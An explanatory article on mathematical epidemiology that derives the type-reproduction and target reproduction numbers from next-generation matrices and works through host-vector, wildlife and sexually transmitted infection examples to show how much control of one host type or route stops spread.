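# Type-reproduction and target reproduction numbers: how much control of one host class stops spread in all of them

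## Host types, next-generation matrices and the limits of R0

Many infections live in more than one kind of host. Malaria and dengue pass between people and mosquitoes, and West Nile virus passes between mosquitoes and birds. A health authority can rarely act on all of these hosts equally. It may, for example, vaccinate people or spray mosquitoes, but not both. Mathematical epidemiologists use two related quantities to work out whether controlling only some hosts can stop the infection in all of them, and how much control that would take. *A new method for estimating the effort required to control an infectious disease* (Roberts and Heesterbeek, 2003) introduced the type-reproduction number, for control of a chosen kind of host. The target reproduction number, introduced in 2013, extends the idea to control of particular routes of transmission. Both build on the basic reproduction number,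 $R_0$, and on a table of who infects whom.

### The table of who infects whom

A *host type* is a group of hosts that a model treats as alike in how they catch the infection and pass it on. Hosts can be grouped by species, age, sex or sexual activity, for example, and the modeller decides how finely to divide them. For each pair of types, $k_{ij}$ is the expected number of new cases of type $i$ that one case of type $j$ causes over its whole infectious period, in a population where everyone is still susceptible. The square table $K$ of these numbers is the *next-generation matrix*.

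Column $j$ of the table lists everything that a case of type $j$ produces, and row $i$ lists every way in which a host of type $i$ can catch the infection. A vaccine for type $i$ therefore shrinks row $i$, while a treatment that makes cases of type $j$ less infectious shrinks column $j$. (Some authors put the infecting type first. *Bounds on R0 and final epidemic size* (2026) does so, for instance. That swaps rows and columns but leaves the eigenvalues, and so $R_0$, unchanged.)

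The entries come from following a single case through its life. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, treat each new infection as an "epidemiological birth" and count offspring. One of their examples is an infection that passes only between women (type 1) and men (type 2). The number of women whom one newly infected man infects is

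$$k_{12}=\frac{\nu_2}{\nu_2+\mu}\cdot\beta_1\frac{N_1}{N_2}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma_2+\mu}.$$

The first factor is the chance that he survives the latent period and becomes infectious, where $\nu_2$ is the rate of leaving latency and $\mu$ the death rate. The second is the rate at which he infects women, where $\beta_1$ is the transmission parameter and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of women and men. The third is how long he stays infectious before he recovers, at rate $\gamma_2$, or dies.

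The method does not depend on biology, so $k_{ij}$ can also be the expected number of new copies that one running copy of a program on machines of type $j$ sets up on machines of type $i$. Researchers have already applied the method to software. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) builds a two-type matrix for contaminated data and contaminated AI models, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures a reproduction number for infections that pass between AI agents.

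### From the table to R0

With one host type the table has a single entry, and that entry is $R_0$. With several types it is less clear what "the number of people a case infects" should mean. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, works through a small example with adults as type 1 and children as type 2:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.58 & 0.84\\ 0.14 & 1.72\end{pmatrix}$$

An infected adult infects 1.72 people on average (1.58 adults and 0.14 children), and an infected child infects 2.56. The average for a group of cases therefore depends on its mix of adults and children, but this mix soon settles over successive generations. One adult and one child produce 2.42 adults and 1.86 children, so the next generation is 2.14 times as large. The generation after that is larger again by a factor of 2.09. The factor falls towards 2 as the mix approaches two adults for every child. A group with exactly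 that mix keeps it and doubles in size, since two adults and one child produce four adults and two children.

A mix of cases that the matrix only rescales is an *eigenvector*, and the scale factor is its *eigenvalue*. Brouwer's matrix has the eigenvalues 2 and 1.3, so after many generations cases grow by a factor close to 2 per generation. The *spectral radius* of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and for $K$ it is the long-run growth factor per generation. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990) defined $R_0$ as this number in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*. $R_0$ is usually described as the number of new cases that a "typical" case causes in a fully susceptible population, and their paper defined a typical case precisely, as one drawn from the mix into which the infection settles.

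They had a reason for not simply taking the worst case, the type that infects the most others. Suppose that one infected person infects 8 mosquitoes and that one infected mosquito infects half a person on average. One human case leads to 8 mosquito cases, then to 4 human cases, then to 32 mosquito cases. The number 8 overstates the growth, because every step that multiplies by 8 comes before one that multiplies by a half. A round trip multiplies the human cases by 4, so the average factor per generation is $\sqrt{4}=2$. (Here the generations never settle into a steady mix. The matrix has the eigenvalues 2 and −2, and growth goes on alternating between the two steps. The spectral radius still gives the right average.)

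Brouwer has another matrix that shows how far a single column can mislead:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.70 & 0.40\\ 0 & 0.80\end{pmatrix}$$

A type-2 case causes 1.2 new cases on average, but the infection dies out because both eigenvalues of the next-generation matrix, 0.8 and 0.7, are below 1. Starting from one type-2 case, the generations grow slightly at first, to about 1.24 cases, then shrink below one case by the fifth. They shrink because too many of the new cases are of type 1, which cause fewer than one new case each on average and never infect type 2.

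That zero makes $C$ *reducible*. A next-generation matrix is *irreducible* if every type can eventually infect every other, directly or through a chain of other types. The matrix for malaria in people and mosquitoes is irreducible, even though people do not infect people. A matrix is reducible if it includes a dead-end host, which catches the infection but never passes it on. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz needed irreducibility to guarantee that *any* introduction of the infection sets off an epidemic when $R_0$ exceeds 1. A first case in a dead-end host causes no further cases, however large $R_0$ is, and vaccinating that host does not protect the others.

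When $R_0$ is below 1, an infection newly introduced into a population where nearly everyone is susceptible dies out. Even in this early phase, a high $R_0$ does not by itself mean fast spread, since generations may be long. In some models, an established infection can persist with $R_0$ below 1. *The pluses and minuses of R0* (Roberts, 2007) reviews several ways this can happen, including when recovered hosts are more susceptible than hosts that never had the disease.

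### The rule for uniform control

Suppose a vaccine protects completely and reaches the same fraction $v$ of every host type. Of the contacts that would have produced a case of type $i$, a fraction $v$ now fall on a protected host and produce nothing. Each $k_{ij}$ becomes $(1-v)k_{ij}$, and the whole matrix becomes $(1-v)K$. Multiplying a matrix by a constant multiplies all its eigenvalues by that constant, so the new growth factor is $(1-v)R_0$. It falls below 1 exactly when

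$$v>1-\frac{1}{R_0}.$$

This is the herd-immunity threshold. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (Van den Driessche, 2017) collects estimates of $R_0$ that give widely varying thresholds. Ebola in Guinea in 2014 had an $R_0$ of about 1.51, so stopping its spread required protecting 34% of the population. The threshold was 78% for smallpox on the Indian subcontinent around 1970, with an $R_0$ of 4.5, and 93% for measles in Ghana in the 1960s, with an $R_0$ of 14.5.

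The derivation relied on even control only where it took the same factor $(1-v)$ out of every entry. If a programme reaches one type and misses the others, some rows shrink and the rest stay the same. There is then no common factor to take out, so the step from $K$ to $(1-v)R_0$ fails.

### Protecting one type only

The host-vector system, with people as type 1 and mosquitoes as type 2, is the simplest case in which to see what goes wrong. People do not infect people and mosquitoes do not infect mosquitoes, so $k_{11}=k_{22}=0$:

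$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0 & k_{12}\\ k_{21} & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_0=\sqrt{k_{12}k_{21}}.$$

Now vaccinate a fraction $v$ of the people and do nothing about the mosquitoes. Only the first row shrinks. The growth factor becomes $\sqrt{(1-v)k_{12}k_{21}}$, or $R_0\sqrt{1-v}$, and it drops below 1 when

$$v>1-\frac{1}{R_0^2}.$$

When $R_0=2$, the uniform rule gives 50%, but vaccinating half of the people leaves a growth factor of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the number of cases still doubles with every round trip. The 50% figure is correct for a programme that protects half of the people *and* half of the mosquitoes, because this halves the round-trip factor twice, from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1. A programme for people alone acts on only one of the two steps, so it must reduce that step by the whole factor of 4, which means vaccinating 75% of people.

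The square root is arguably part of the problem. Roberts concedes that averaging over people and mosquitoes is strange, though it gives a valid threshold. The malaria modeller MacDonald instead counted the human cases that arise from one human case by way of mosquitoes, which gives $k_{12}k_{21}=4$ with no square root. With this value, the usual rule gives 75%, the right answer for human vaccination. Brouwer explains that the two versions differ in whether an infected mosquito counts as a new infection or as a stage on the way to the next human one, and that both cross 1 at the same point.

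*The Failure of R0* argues more generally that the next-generation method does not produce a unique $R_0$, because the modeller decides which events count as "new" infections. A published $R_0$ of 2 for a mosquito-borne disease could mean that a vaccination campaign must reach 75% of people, or only 50%, depending on whether the published value is a square root.

Agreeing on a convention would not fully repair the rule, however. Suppose that mosquitoes can also infect mosquitoes, as happens with some viruses that an infected female passes to her eggs. Then $k_{22}$ is above 0, and the formula that Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts give for any two-by-two matrix yields

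$$R_0=\tfrac12\left(k_{22}+\sqrt{k_{22}^2+4k_{12}k_{21}}\right).$$

Vaccinating a fraction $v$ of the people again replaces $k_{12}$ by $(1-v)k_{12}$ and leaves $k_{22}$ untouched. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the new matrix solve $\lambda^2-k_{22}\lambda-(1-v)k_{12}k_{21}=0$. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the point at which growth stops, and the requirement is

$$v>1-\frac{1-k_{22}}{k_{12}k_{21}},\qquad\text{provided that } k_{22}<1.$$

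This expression contains $k_{22}$ and the product $k_{12}k_{21}$ separately, and many pairs of these values give the same $R_0$. The four systems below all have an $R_0$ of exactly 2 under the square-root convention.

| Mosquito-to-mosquito cases, $k_{22}$ | Round trip, $k_{12}k_{21}$ | $R_0$ | Share of people to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | more than 75% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | more than 83% |
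| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2 | more than 92% |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | no share is enough |

In the last system, each infected mosquito infects 1.2 others without any help from people. Even if a perfect vaccine protected every person, the infection would still grow by 20% per generation among mosquitoes. Epidemiologists call a type, or group of types, that can sustain the infection on its own a *reservoir*, and $R_0$ alone does not show whether one exists. The error can also be in the opposite direction. If people infect people ($k_{11}=1$), mosquitoes do not infect mosquitoes and the round trip is 2, then $R_0$ is again 2, but protecting 67% of people is enough because the vaccine blocks infection from both people and mosquitoes.

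Roberts found the same problem in a model of a sexually transmitted infection with three types: high-risk women (type 1), other women (type 2) and men (type 3). Protecting a fraction $v$ of the high-risk women changes the growth factor to $\sqrt{(1-v)k_{13}k_{31}+k_{23}k_{32}}$, which reduces only the first term. If $k_{23}k_{32}$ is above 1, men and the other women keep the infection going between them, even if the high-risk group was responsible for most of the original $R_0$.

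In Brouwer's example of adults and children, each group is a reservoir for the other. Vaccinating every adult still leaves each infected child infecting an average of 1.72 other children, and vaccinating every child leaves each infected adult infecting an average of 1.58 other adults. No programme confined to one group can therefore stop the spread, but because $R_0$ is 2, protecting slightly more than half of each group will.

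## The type-reproduction number, 2003 to 2007

In Brouwer's example of adults and children, no programme for one group can stop the infection. In other systems one group is enough, and a health authority needs to know how much of that group to protect. In the calculations so far, finding this share meant shrinking part of the matrix and solving for its eigenvalues again for every new target. Roberts and Heesterbeek replaced that procedure in 2003 with a single number for each host type. Their *type-reproduction number* $T$ is the expected number of cases in the targeted type that one case of that type causes, either directly or through chains of infection that pass only through other types. The share of the type to protect is $1-1/T$, the same rule as for uniform control with $T$ in place of $R_0$.

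### From one case back to the same type

Take an infection of farm animals (type 1) and wild animals (type 2), with invented numbers:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.5\\ 0.6 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

An infected farm animal infects 0.8 other farm animals and 0.6 wild animals on average. An infected wild animal infects 0.5 farm animals and 0.7 other wild animals. Neither species can sustain the infection alone, since 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1, but the two together can because $R_0$ is 1.3.

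The calculation of $T$ for farm animals starts with one infected farm animal. The 0.8 farm animals it infects count toward the total, but the infections they cause later do not, because each of them starts a new count. The first animal also infects 0.6 wild animals, which have to be followed. They infect $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ farm animals, which join the total, and $0.7\times0.6=0.42$ more wild animals, which have to be followed in turn.

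| Generation | New farm cases | Total so far | Wild cases still to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.31 | 0.294 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 1.457 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 1.560 | 0.144 |

From the second generation on, each addition is 0.7 times the one before. These additions sum to $0.3/(1-0.7)=1$, so $T=0.8+1=1.8$.

The same counting method works for any number of types. Let $e$ be a column with a 1 in first place and zeros below, representing one case of type 1. Then $Ke$ is the next generation, and $e'Ke$, where $e'$ is $e$ written as a row, is the number of type-1 cases in it, $k_{11}$. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps the type-1 cases in a list and deletes all others, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Then $I-P$ deletes the type-1 cases and keeps the others. Applying $I-P$ after each generation cuts every branch where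 it returns to type 1.

After the first generation, the cases still to follow are $(I-P)Ke$. They cause $K(I-P)Ke$ new cases, of which $e'K(I-P)Ke$ are of type 1. Another cut and another generation give the next term, and the total is

$$T=e'Ke+e'K(I-P)Ke+e'K\big[(I-P)K\big]^2e+\cdots$$

The matrix $(I-P)K$ is $K$ with its first row set to zero. It is the *residual matrix*, what remains of $K$ without the entries that the programme targets. For an ordinary number $x$ between −1 and 1, the series $1+x+x^2+\cdots$ adds up to $1/(1-x)$. The matrix version has the same form as long as the spectral radius of the residual matrix is below 1, and it gives the formula of Roberts and Heesterbeek:

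$$T=e'K\big(I-(I-P)K\big)^{-1}e.$$

With two types, the column $(I-(I-P)K)^{-1}e$ has the entries 1 and $k_{21}/(1-k_{22})$. These are the original case and all the type-2 cases that follow from it before the infection returns to type 1. Multiplying by the first row of $K$ gives

$$T_1=k_{11}+\frac{k_{12}k_{21}}{1-k_{22}}.$$

*Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control* (Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche, 2012) draws this sum as a tree. It expands $1/(1-k_{22})$ as $1+k_{22}+k_{22}^2+\cdots$, so that each term matches one path through the tree. For example, the term $k_{12}k_{22}^2k_{21}$ matches the path from a farm animal to a wild one, then to two more wild animals in succession, and back to a farm animal.

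When neither type infects its own kind, as with people and mosquitoes in the simplest malaria model, the formula reduces to $T_1=k_{12}k_{21}=R_0^2$. MacDonald's count of human cases per human case was therefore a type-reproduction number before the term existed. The formula also matches the earlier results for mosquitoes that infect other mosquitoes. With $k_{22}=0.5$ and $k_{12}k_{21}=3$, $T_1$ for people is $3/(1-0.5)=6$, so the control needed among people is $1-1/6$, or about 83%.

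### Why the critical effort is 1 − 1/T

Uniform control has a simple rule because it takes the same factor out of every entry of $K$. Control of one type does not, but it does take the same factor out of every *path* in $T$. Each path ends with the infection of a type-1 host, and no earlier step infects one. If a perfect vaccine protects a fraction $v$ of type 1, the last step of each path succeeds only $1-v$ times as often and the other steps are unaffected. Every term shrinks by the factor $1-v$, so $T$ becomes $(1-v)T$. This is below 1 when

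$$v>1-\frac1T.$$

For the farm animals, $1-1/1.8$ is 44%. Dividing the first row of $K$ by 1.8 gives a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is exactly 1, which confirms this.

This rule would be of little use if $T$ could fall below 1 while the infection went on spreading elsewhere. Roberts and Heesterbeek proved that this cannot happen where $T$ exists: $T$ is below 1 exactly when $R_0$ is. The reason is visible in the table of farm cases. Suppose that all cases grow by a factor $\lambda$ per generation. Some of today's farm cases come directly from farm cases one generation back, when there were fewer by a factor $\lambda$. Others come through wild animals from farm cases two generations back, when there were fewer by $\lambda^2$, and so on. These contributions have to add up to today's number, which requires

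$$\frac{0.8}{\lambda}+\frac{0.3}{\lambda^2}+\frac{0.21}{\lambda^3}+\cdots=1.$$

The solution is $\lambda=1.3$, which is $R_0$. At $\lambda=1$ the left side is $T$. If $T$ is above 1, $\lambda$ has to be above 1 to bring the sum down to 1, and if $T$ is below 1, $\lambda$ has to be below 1.

The equation also shows why $T$ is larger than $R_0$ here. Infection that returns by way of wild animals takes two generations or more, so part of the growth that $T$ measures builds up over more than one generation. Shuai and colleagues prove that if a programme leaves some routes of infection alone in an irreducible system, then either $1<R_0<T$ or $T<R_0<1$, unless both numbers are exactly 1. A programme for one type must therefore reach a larger share of that type than a uniform programme must reach of the whole population. In the example, the shares are 44% of farm animals and 23% of all animals.

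The critical effort is the fraction by which infections of the targeted type have to fall, and it equals the required vaccine coverage only if the vaccine is perfect. If the vaccine prevents 80% of infections in the animals that receive it, coverage has to exceed 56%. A vaccine that prevents only 40% cannot stop this infection even if every farm animal receives it.

In models where an established infection can persist with $R_0$ below 1, it can also persist with $T$ below 1. An effort just above $1-1/T$ then prevents new invasions but may fail to remove an established infection.

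### When the other types form a reservoir

The series for $T$ has a finite sum only if the spectral radius of the residual matrix is below 1. That spectral radius is the growth factor the infection would have if every host of the targeted type were protected. If the remaining types cannot sustain the infection by themselves, $T$ is finite and some level of control will work. If they can, one case of the targeted type starts chains of infection in the other types that grow without limit and keep producing new cases of the targeted type. $T$ is then undefined, and controlling that type alone cannot stop the spread.

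In the farm example, the residual growth factor is $k_{22}$, the number of wild animals that one wild animal infects. The table shows what happens as it rises while the other three entries stay the same.

| Wild-to-wild cases, $k_{22}$ | $R_0$ | $T$ for farm animals | Farm animals to protect | Or wild animals to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.30 | 1.8 | more than 44% | more than 55% |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 3.8 | more than 74% | more than 58% |
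| 0.99 | 1.45 | 30.8 | more than 97% | more than 60% |
| 1.1 | 1.52 | undefined | no share is enough | more than 62% |

$R_0$ rises smoothly through the table, but $T$ shows an important change between the last two rows. At $k_{22}=0.99$, one infected farm animal leads to 60 wild cases before the chains die out, and those wild cases infect 30 farm animals. At $k_{22}=1.1$, the chains among wild animals never die out on average.

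This is easy to miss because the formula still returns a number, so the residual matrix has to be checked first. For the last row, the formula gives $0.8+0.3/(1-1.1)=-2.2$, which cannot be a number of cases. But if farm animals infected 5 others of their kind instead of 0.8, the result would be $5-3=2$. This would wrongly suggest that protecting half of the farm animals is enough, when even protecting all of them would fail.

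An undefined $T$ thus means that the untargeted types include a reservoir, and Roberts and Heesterbeek proposed their method partly to find reservoirs. In the last row, the reservoir is the wild animals. $T$ for wild animals is still finite, at 2.6, because each farm animal infects only 0.8 other farm animals on average. Vaccinating wild animals, if there were a practical way to do it, could therefore stop the infection even though vaccinating farm animals could not.

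A reservoir need not be a single type. In Roberts's model of a sexually transmitted infection among high-risk women (type 1), other women (type 2) and men (type 3), the last two can form one together. For high-risk women,

$$T=\frac{k_{13}k_{31}}{1-k_{23}k_{32}},$$

which is undefined if $k_{23}k_{32}$ is 1 or more. Looking only at the diagonal of $K$, where every entry is zero, would not reveal this reservoir.

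Some types can never be a reservoir. Roberts also describes a model, motivated by hepatitis B, in which people catch the infection either by contact (type 1) or from their mothers at birth (type 2). Everyone infected at birth is a long-term carrier, and each such carrier has

$$k_{22}=\frac{\kappa\mu}{\delta+\mu}$$

children who are born carriers. Here $\mu$ is the birth rate, which equals the death rate, $\delta$ is the rate at which carriers recover, and $\kappa$ is the proportion of carriers' children who are born infected. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1, $k_{22}$ is below 1 for any positive $\delta$. $T$ for infection by contact is therefore always finite, and preventing enough infections by contact stops new outbreaks even if nobody prevents infection at birth.

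Infection at birth makes control harder. For one set of curves, Roberts uses $\kappa=1$, $\mu=1/70$ and $\delta=0.025$ per year, so $k_{22}$ is 0.36. Each new carrier then starts a family line of $1/(1-0.36)$, or about 1.6, carriers on average, counting the first. Every carrier in the line can infect others by contact.

The example also shows that the matrix groups cases into types by how they differ at the moment of infection. Carriers as a whole are not a type, because many of them caught the infection by contact and became carriers only later. A programme aimed at a later stage of the disease needs a different quantity. *Approximating reproduction numbers* (2023) describes the *state reproduction number*, which can take any stage as its target, such as the phase with symptoms or the phase without.

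### Targeting several types together

If the untargeted types form a reservoir, the programme has to take in at least part of it. Suppose that in Roberts's model $k_{13}k_{31}=0.8$ and $k_{23}k_{32}=1.2$. Vaccinating high-risk women alone cannot work. To see whether vaccinating all women can, follow infections from a woman until they return to a woman of either group. The result is no longer one number, because there are two groups to start from and two to return to. It is a smaller next-generation matrix for the targeted types alone:

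$$\begin{pmatrix}k_{13}k_{31} & k_{13}k_{32}\\ k_{23}k_{31} & k_{23}k_{32}\end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry is the expected number of cases that one case in one group of women causes, through men, in the same group or the other. $T$ for the two groups together is the spectral radius of this matrix, $k_{13}k_{31}+k_{23}k_{32}=2$. Protecting more than half of the women in each group is therefore enough to stop the spread.

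In general, $P$ now keeps all the targeted types, and

$$T=\rho\Big(PK\big(I-(I-P)K\big)^{-1}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ stands for the spectral radius. The untargeted types must again be unable to sustain the infection. If the programme targets every type, $P$ is the identity matrix, nothing is left over and $T$ is simply $R_0$. For anything between one type and all of them, $T$ is a growth factor averaged over the targeted types, and the rule $1-1/T$ assumes that the programme protects the same share of each.

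The argument about paths is harder to apply to a spectral radius. Lewis, Shuai and van den Driessche, in *A general theory for target reproduction numbers*, give a short algebraic proof that covers one type or several. They split $K$ into $B+C$, where $C$ holds the targeted entries and $B$ is the residual matrix. In this notation $T$ is the spectral radius of $C(I-B)^{-1}$, so there is a row $x$ of numbers, none negative and not all zero, with

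$$x\,C(I-B)^{-1}=T\,x.$$

Multiplying both sides on the right by $I-B$ gives $xC=Tx-TxB$. Dividing by $T$ and rearranging gives

$$x\Big(B+\frac1T\,C\Big)=x.$$

The matrix in brackets is $K$ with each targeted entry divided by $T$, and the equation means that 1 is one of its eigenvalues. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the spectral radius is the only eigenvalue of an irreducible nonnegative matrix that can have a nonnegative eigenvector. The growth factor under control is therefore exactly 1. Dividing an entry by $T$ removes a fraction $1-1/T$ of it, which is the critical effort. If $T$ is above 1, the division shrinks the targeted entries and brings growth down to 1, so $R_0$, the growth factor without control, must be above 1. If $T$ is below 1, the division enlarges those entries and brings growth up to 1, so $R_0$ must be below 1.

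Sometimes a health authority can choose between a narrow and a broad target. With $k_{13}k_{31}=1.5$ and $k_{23}k_{32}=0.5$, $T$ is 3 for high-risk women and 2 for all women, so the authority could protect either 67% of high-risk women or 50% of all women. Because the groups differ in size, *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, which tests epidemic control aimed at different social groups, makes such percentages comparable by multiplying the critical share by the group's share of the population. If high-risk women are 5% of the population and all women are 50%, the narrow programme has to protect 3.3% of the population and the broad one 25%. The narrow programme is much smaller, provided that the authority can find two thirds of the high-risk women.

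### Protecting susceptible hosts or treating infected ones

In *The type-reproduction number T in models for infectious disease control* (2007), Heesterbeek and Roberts distinguished two ways of controlling a host type. *S-control*, such as vaccination, reduces the number of susceptible hosts of that type, which lowers the entries in its row of $K$. *I-control*, such as treatment or isolation, reduces transmission from infected hosts of that type, which lowers the entries in its column.

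S-control and I-control need the same effort, $1-1/T$, although they reduce different entries. In the farm example, S-control reduces the 0.8 and the 0.5 in the first row, and I-control reduces the 0.8 and the 0.6 in the first column. The effort is the same because every path in $T$ leaves the farm animals once, at its first step, and returns to them once, at its last. I-control makes the first step rarer and S-control the last, so either one multiplies the path's contribution by the same factor. (When a farm animal infects another directly, the first step is also the last.) Shuai and colleagues confirm this for two types by calculating the row and column cases separately; both give $k_{11}+k_{12}k_{21}/(1-k_{22})$.

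For treatment, it is often more natural to express the effort as a rate. Roberts supposes that infected high-risk women recover at rate $\gamma$ without treatment, and that treatment cures them at an additional rate $q$. Their average infectious period falls from $1/\gamma$ to $1/(\gamma+q)$, so $T$ becomes $T\gamma/(\gamma+q)$ and the infection dies out if

$$\frac{q}{\gamma}>T-1.$$

With $T=3$, treatment has to cure women at more than twice the natural recovery rate. This cuts the infectious period to less than a third of its natural length, the same 67% reduction that vaccination would have to achieve.

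Many programmes combine S-control and I-control. If S-control removes a fraction $v$ of the infections that reach the targeted type, and I-control removes a fraction $c$ of those that its cases cause, both reductions apply to each path and $T$ becomes $(1-v)(1-c)T$. There is no longer a single critical effort, because different combinations of $v$ and $c$ can bring $T$ to 1. When $T$ is 4, for example, reductions of 50% and 50% do so, as do reductions of 60% and 37.5%. Lewis and colleagues give a general equation for two simultaneous programmes, in which an entry that both target is reduced twice.

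Spraying against mosquitoes combines the two in a single measure, because insecticide kills infected and uninfected mosquitoes alike. Suppose that new mosquitoes emerge at a constant rate and die at rate $\mu$, and that spraying adds a death rate $s$. The mosquito population falls by the factor $\mu/(\mu+s)$, so an infected person infects fewer mosquitoes. Infected mosquitoes also live for a shorter time, $1/(\mu+s)$ instead of $1/\mu$, so each infects fewer people, by the same factor. The condition for stopping the infection is therefore quadratic in $s$:

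$$\Big(1+\frac{s}{\mu}\Big)^2>T.$$

If $T=4$, spraying has to do no more than double the death rate, which halves both the mosquito population and the lifespan of each mosquito. The simple formula would ask for a 75% reduction, or a fourfold death rate, and so overstates the work. In this model the right reduction is $1-1/\sqrt{T}$. Since $T=R_0^2$ when people and mosquitoes infect only each other, this equals $1-1/R_0$. The uniform rule, which is wrong for vaccinating people, turns out to be right for spraying mosquitoes, because spraying reduces both steps of the round trip equally. (Malaria parasites also have to develop inside a mosquito before it can infect anyone. Spraying kills some mosquitoes during this time, so the effort needed is lower still.)

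A vaccine can also have both effects. Suppose that vaccinated farm animals are half as likely to catch the infection and half as infectious if they do. A vaccinated animal then contributes a quarter of what an unvaccinated one does. With coverage $v$, $T$ becomes $(1-0.75v)T$, which is linear in $v$, and for $T=1.8$ coverage has to exceed 59%. The quadratic, which treats the two effects as separate reductions of $0.5v$ each, would give 51%. This is too low because the quadratic applies the reduced infectiousness equally to every infected animal, when only the vaccinated ones are less infectious. They are a minority of the infected because the vaccine also protects them from infection.

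These measures all act on a whole row, a whole column or both. A fence between pasture and woodland instead reduces only the infections that pass between farm and wild animals, $k_{12}$ and $k_{21}$. The effort needed then depends on the target reproduction number, which applies the same reasoning to single entries of the matrix.

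## The target reproduction number, 2013 to 2015

Shuai and colleagues extended $T$ from whole host types to chosen entries of $K$ so that it would cover measures like the fence between pasture and woodland. Their paper appeared online in 2012 and in print in 2013. Its examples include keeping children away from contaminated water during a cholera outbreak, and reducing the spread of Nipah virus among pigs without affecting contacts among bats or people.

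Let $S$ be the set of entries that a programme targets, and let $K_S$ be the matrix that keeps those entries of $K$ and has zeros everywhere else. The residual matrix is $K-K_S$. If its spectral radius is below 1, the *target reproduction number* is

$$T_S=\rho\big(K_S(I-K+K_S)^{-1}\big),$$

and the programme has to reduce every entry in $S$ by more than $1-1/T_S$. This is the expression $C(I-B)^{-1}$ from the proof by Lewis and colleagues, with $K_S$ as $C$. Their proof nowhere assumes that the targeted entries fill a row, so the critical effort needs no new argument. If $S$ is a whole row or a whole column, $T_S$ is the type-reproduction number. If $S$ is all of $K$, $T_S$ is $R_0$.

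### One route between two types

The farm example had

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.5\\ 0.6 & 0.7\end{pmatrix},$$

with farm animals as type 1 and wild animals as type 2. Suppose that a measure reduces only infection from wild to farm animals, $k_{12}$. The thing to count is now crossings from wild to farm, and $T_{12}$ is the number of further crossings that one crossing leads to.

Each crossing from wild to farm animals infects one farm animal, which starts a line of infections within the farm totalling $1/(1-0.8)=5$ cases, including the first. These five infect 0.6 wild animals each, or 3 in total, and each of those 3 starts a line of $1/(1-0.7)=3.33$ wild cases, for a total of 10. The 10 wild animals infect 0.5 farm animals each, so one crossing leads to 5 more. Therefore $T_{12}=5$, and the measure has to prevent more than 80% of crossings. Protecting farm animals against infection from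 both species required preventing only 44% of infections.

The definition gives the same result for any two types. With only $k_{12}$ in $K_S$,

$$K_S(I-K+K_S)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{k_{12}k_{21}}{(1-k_{11})(1-k_{22})} & \dfrac{k_{12}}{1-k_{22}}\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only nonzero eigenvalue of this matrix is its top left entry, so

$$T_{12}=\frac{k_{12}k_{21}}{(1-k_{11})(1-k_{22})},\qquad\text{provided that } k_{11}<1 \text{ and } k_{22}<1.$$

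Both conditions are necessary because the measure leaves infection within each type alone, so neither type may be a reservoir.

Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 leaves the formula unchanged, so $T_{21}=T_{12}$. Control aimed only at infections from farm to wild animals must therefore also prevent 80% of those infections. The two directions need the same control because, with only two types, an infection that has crossed one way must cross back before it can cross that way again.

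A measure could also target infection among farm animals, $k_{11}$, and leave the other three entries alone. After one farm-to-farm infection, the new case may infect other farm animals directly or by way of wild animals. The detour through wild animals produces

$$q=\frac{k_{12}k_{21}}{1-k_{22}}$$

farm cases per farm case. Detours can follow one another, so the cases that arise before the next farm-to-farm infection number $1+q+q^2+\cdots=1/(1-q)$, counting the first. Each of them infects $k_{11}$ farm animals directly. Therefore

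$$T_{11}=\frac{k_{11}}{1-q}=\frac{k_{11}(1-k_{22})}{1-k_{22}-k_{12}k_{21}},\qquad\text{provided that } k_{22}+k_{12}k_{21}<1,$$

and, with the labels exchanged,

$$T_{22}=\frac{k_{22}(1-k_{11})}{1-k_{11}-k_{12}k_{21}},\qquad\text{provided that } k_{11}+k_{12}k_{21}<1.$$

Both conditions fail in the farm example. For farm-to-farm infection the sum is $0.7+0.3=1$, so preventing all farm-to-farm infection only holds the number of cases steady. For wild-to-wild infection the sum is 1.1, so the infection still grows by 8% per generation after all wild-to-wild infection is prevented.

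Nipah virus illustrates such conditions. Bats contaminate fruit, which infects people and pigs. Shuai and colleagues find that reducing spread among pigs can eliminate the virus only if bats cannot sustain it among themselves and $k_{11}+k_{12}k_{21}$ is below 1, where people are type 1 and pigs are type 2.

### The correction of 2015

The definition printed in 2013 replaced $K_S$ with a product of $K$ and two projection matrices, one to keep the rows containing targeted entries and one to keep their columns. That product keeps *every* entry where one of those rows meets one of those columns. This makes no difference when only $k_{12}$ is targeted, since row 1 and column 2 meet only there. But the fence targets both $k_{12}$ and $k_{21}$, so the product keeps rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2, which meet in all four entries. Taken literally, the formula then gives $R_0$, or 1.3, which implies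 that the fence must stop 23% of crossings.

The right number follows from the one-way result. A fence that divides both crossing entries by the same factor divides the round trip by the square of that factor, as spraying did for mosquitoes, so

$$T_S=\sqrt{\frac{k_{12}k_{21}}{(1-k_{11})(1-k_{22})}}=\sqrt5\approx2.24.$$

The fence has to stop 55% of crossings in each direction. At 23%, the infection would go on growing by 17% per generation.

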